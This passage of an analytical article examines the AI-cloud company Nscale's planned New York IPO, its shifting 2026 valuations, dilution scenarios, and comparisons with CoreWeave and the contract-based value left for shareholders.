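Nscale's choice of New York makes sense because its two main customers and three lead banks are American, and its largest campuses are in West Virginia and Texas. CoreWeave and Nebius are listed in the US, so American fund managers and analysts already follow neoclouds and can compare Nscale with those two companies.

New York also suits the amount Nscale wants to raise. In August it hoped to raise up to $3 billion, while all of London's IPOs in 2024 together raised less than £1 billion. To raise that much in London, Nscale would have needed either a few very large British buyers or the same American funds it can reach more easily in New York.

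The choice is awkward for Britain, whose ministers have promoted Nscale as a national champion. Arm, the Cambridge chip designer, listed in New York in 2023 after the government had lobbied for a London listing. Critics argue that Britain supports companies when they are small, then loses the trading, the fees and much of the ownership when they grow. A New York listing also generally keeps a company out of the FTSE indices, so British pension funds that track those indices won't automatically buy its shares.

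Defenders answer that a company can raise money abroad and still employ people and pay tax at home. Nscale will remain an English company based in London, and British investors can buy American shares fairly easily. The defenders' argument seems the better one here, because Britain mainly wanted computing capacity from Nscale, and a London listing would not have brought power to Loughton any sooner. FT Alphaville, the Financial Times' markets blog, instead criticised the price of the IPO, calling a $35 billion valuation "heroic", according to The Week.

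### From $14.6 billion to $35 billion, and back down

Investors have bought shares at only the first of the valuations reported in 2026, $14.6 billion. Cygnus (2026), in *Nvidia-backed Nscale valued at $14.6 billion in fresh $2 billion funding round*, saw that valuation as a sign of strong demand for large-scale AI infrastructure. The table compares each valuation with the latest contracted revenue at the time and with quarterly revenue multiplied by four. The quarterly revenue is from the first quarter for the March valuation, the second quarter for August and September, and the third quarter for December.

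| Date in 2026 | Valuation | What it was | Per $1 of contracted revenue | Multiple of annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $14.6 billion | price paid | $0.38 | 99 |
| Early August | up to $25 billion | target | $0.49 | 60 |
| Early September | $30 billion | cap in the convertible notes | $0.29 | 72 |
| September | $35 billion | target | $0.34 | 84 |
| December | $16 billion to $19 billion | investors' suggestion | $0.15 to $0.18 | 24 to 28 |

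The $25 billion valuation appeared in Chinese business news at the end of July and in a newsletter, IPO Watch's *nvidia backs the next 25b ai ipo*, which described it as a figure the company was floating. Bloomberg's sources still gave no valuation on 21 August, according to Deutscher. The $30 billion valuation comes from a Bloomberg report on the notes, and nobody bought shares at that valuation.

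Telecompaper's *Nscale sets co-ordinates for IPO in New York* attributes the $35 billion valuation to unspecified reports. Most later articles repeated the figure, and some called the sale a "$35 billion IPO". That is misleading, because $35 billion is the value of the whole company, and Nscale hoped to raise less than a tenth of that.

Nscale's $35 billion valuation in September was slightly lower per dollar of contracted revenue than the price investors paid in March. But contracted revenue had nearly tripled since the end of 2025, mostly through one agreement with Anthropic for a building that didn't yet exist. Valuing Nscale on its contracts would have added more than $15 billion to its price on the day Anthropic signed.

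The investors who suggested $16 billion to $19 billion seem to have given it almost no value. Adding the $3.36 billion of convertible notes to the March valuation gives about $18 billion, roughly the middle of their range. If the range includes the shares the notes will convert into, these investors valued the business at about its March level, before Anthropic signed and Nscale agreed to buy Anyscale.

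The lower the listing price, the more of the company Nscale's existing owners would give up. The table shows how much, assuming that Nscale raises $3 billion and the notes convert at a 10% discount, or at the cap where that price is lower. It also assumes that the valuation includes all the new shares.

| Valuation | IPO buyers | Noteholders | Total given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 billion | 8.6% | 11.2% | 19.8% |
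| $19 billion | 15.8% | 19.6% | 35.4% |
| $16 billion | 18.8% | 23.3% | 42.1% |

At the bottom of the range, existing shareholders would give up more than twice as much of the company for the same money. Nscale therefore has good reason to wait if it expects a better price in March. But if it has to raise money before then, it will negotiate with investors who know how much it needs.

### CoreWeave's IPO and its shares since

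Nscale could still list successfully after cutting its price, as CoreWeave did. In March 2025, as the stock market fell, CoreWeave reduced its planned IPO from about $4 billion to $2.7 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Nscale Aims to Raise $2.7 Billion to Build AI Infrastructure*. It eventually raised only about $1.5 billion, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO*. It sold fewer shares than planned, at $40 each instead of the $47 to $55 it had wanted.

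The shares rose from $40 to above $180 in less than three months, by June 2025, but have swung widely since. They fell 25% in the month before IPO Watch's August 2026 newsletter, while shares in Sharon AI, a smaller Australian neocloud, fell 42%. In November they rose 25% in one day, lost about 9% the next and then fell in the wider sell-off. In early December they were still well below their peak.

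In the year before its 2025 IPO, CoreWeave had revenue of $1.9 billion, nearly 60 times Nscale's $33 million for 2025. The offer price valued CoreWeave at roughly $23 billion including share options, or about 12 times that revenue. Even a $16 billion valuation for Nscale would be 24 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, though Nscale is growing faster from a smaller base.

In August, Dina compared Nscale with two American companies that were not yet listed, Crusoe, which private investors valued at nearly $30 billion, and Together AI, valued at $8.3 billion. Crusoe is more similar to Nscale because it also builds large AI campuses, and it has already opened a very large one in Texas, which OpenAI uses. At $35 billion, Nscale would have been worth more than Crusoe despite having far less capacity running.

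### What happens if CoreWeave is valued the same way?

Nscale looks very different depending on whether an investor compares it with CoreWeave by contracts or by revenue. The last two rows show what CoreWeave would be worth at the same ratios that a $35 billion valuation implies for Nscale.

| | Nscale | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | about $167 million | $3.66 billion |
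| Contracted revenue | $105.8 billion | $132.5 billion |
| Debt | $5.5 billion in September | $35 billion in June |
| Value at 33 cents per $1 of contracts | $35 billion | $44 billion |
| Value at 52 times annualized revenue | $35 billion | $767 billion |

Neither contracted revenue nor current revenue gives a sound comparison of Nscale's value with CoreWeave's, because CoreWeave has built far more of its capacity. If the two were valued in proportion to their contracted revenue, CoreWeave would be worth only a quarter more than Nscale, though it already has 22 times the revenue. Using current revenue instead would make CoreWeave worth more than $750 billion, which is just as unreasonable because it ignores all the contracts that Nscale has yet to start.

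Suppose two neoclouds each have $10 billion of contracts and spend a quarter of that revenue on running costs, which leaves $7.5 billion. The first has built everything and has no debt. The second still has to spend $6.7 billion on buildings and chips, so its contracts will leave only $0.8 billion, even if nothing goes wrong. At 33 cents per dollar of contracts, investors would pay $3.3 billion for either company. That would be a bargain for the first, but about four times what the second's contracts will leave.

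If the first company had borrowed $6.7 billion to build, it would also have only $0.8 billion left for shareholders. An investor comparing neoclouds therefore has to subtract both a company's debt and the cost of construction it hasn't yet paid for. CoreWeave's debt is already in its accounts, but most of Nscale's construction bill isn't yet, so a simple comparison makes Nscale look cheaper than it is.

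### What the contracts could leave for shareholders

The same method gives a rough value for Nscale's own contracts. The $6.7 billion in the example is based on Anthropic's building, which needs at least $30 billion of spending to earn up to $44.6 billion, or about 67 cents for each dollar of contracts. At that rate, Nscale would spend $67 billion to deliver the $99.4 billion of contracts it hadn't started in November.

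The table subtracts this amount, running costs and Nscale's $1.9 billion of net debt from the $105.8 billion of contracted revenue. The second row assumes that a third of the construction spending, the same share as in the West Virginia planning documents, goes into buildings and power plants that keep their full value after the contracts end.

| | Running costs 25% of revenue | Running costs 15% of revenue |
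|---|---|---|
| Nothing of value left afterwards | $11 billion | $21 billion |
| Buildings and power plants keep their value | $33 billion | $43 billion |

These numbers could be far off, because some of Nscale's other sites may cost less per dollar of rent than the one in West Virginia, and where Nscale leases space, it pays rent instead of construction costs. Still, on these numbers $35 billion isn't absurd, because it is close to what shareholders could get if Nscale delivers every contract in full and its buildings remain in demand afterwards.

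But the table doesn't account for how long shareholders would wait. Nscale has to spend most of the money before it collects the rent. For an investor who wants 12% a year, every case except the bottom right one comes out below zero. On those terms, the signed contracts alone don't justify $16 billion, let alone $35 billion. The rest of the price has to come from business Nscale hasn't signed yet, or from building much more cheaply than it expects to in West Virginia.

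### Could Nscale be worth $35 billion anyway?

Payne argues that Nscale offers "a fully vertically integrated platform" (quoted in The Week), with one owner for everything from land to software. If customers can't find power elsewhere, the owner of a site with power can charge more. Nscale could also use the same land for several generations of chips.

Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all considered the West Virginia site within a few months, which is good evidence that power is scarce. About 920 MW of the site's first phase still has no tenant, so Nscale could let that space at market rates. Nebius's chief executive has mentioned rents of $20 million to $25 million per megawatt a year, well above Anthropic's $16 million. At $20 million, a second building with the same costs as Anthropic's would leave about $14 billion over six years, compared with $3.5 billion for the first.

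In October, Anthropic was reportedly discussing a second building for about $45 billion, almost exactly what it agreed to pay for the first. If the buildings are the same size and the contracts equally long, the price hadn't risen. Nscale may have to accept the same price because it has few other customers to choose from.

Supporters can also point to Nscale's customers and banks. Microsoft can certainly pay its bills, and Anthropic probably can. 24/7 Wall St. took the large group of banks, led by Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, as a sign that they expected real demand from big investors. This is weak evidence, since banks earn fees from a sale and can lower the offer price if demand disappoints, and the listing was delayed despite their involvement.

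The purchase of Anyscale may also help explain the gap between $19 billion and $35 billion. IPO Watch compared it with CoreWeave's purchase of Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, shortly before CoreWeave's own IPO. Software could earn higher margins than renting out chips. But Nscale agreed to pay $1.65 billion for Anyscale, which would have to become worth many times that to explain much of the gap.

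By contrast, The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* calls the company a "puny" newcomer among neoclouds, despite its fast growth and large contract total. FT Alphaville, also skeptical, described the share sale as a bet that investors will stay enthusiastic about computing projects, and pointed out that Nscale had been worth $14.6 billion only six months earlier. Much of the value added since then comes from promises to build data centers.

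Nscale's backers have been too optimistic about construction before. Jensen Huang expected Nscale to have about 300,000 Nvidia GPUs online by the end of 2026, The Times reported, but it had about 50,000 in mid-November. Nscale also cannot reach the $30 billion in 2027 revenue that Goldman Sachs forecast for the Series C. Investors therefore have good reason to discount the company's next forecast.

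Nscale's dependence on two customers makes the discount larger. If Anthropic left, Nscale would lose $44.6 billion of contracts and probably the loans for the building. Suppose investors thought Nscale was worth $35 billion with Anthropic and $10 billion without it. If they saw a one in four chance of losing Anthropic, they would value Nscale at about $29 billion. They would have to put that chance at 70% to reach $17.5 billion, the middle of the range reported in December. That seems too pessimistic, so they probably also doubt that Nscale would be worth $35 billion even with Anthropic.

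Nscale could narrow the gap by March. A final air permit in West Virginia and signed loans for Anthropic's building would remove two of the main reasons to expect a termination. Audited results showing higher revenue and lower direct costs would also help. The loans matter most because lenders would see the full contracts and construction budget before committing, so their decision could give other investors some confidence. But the lenders may also want Nscale to raise money from shareholders first, and it might then have to accept a lower price to start the building.
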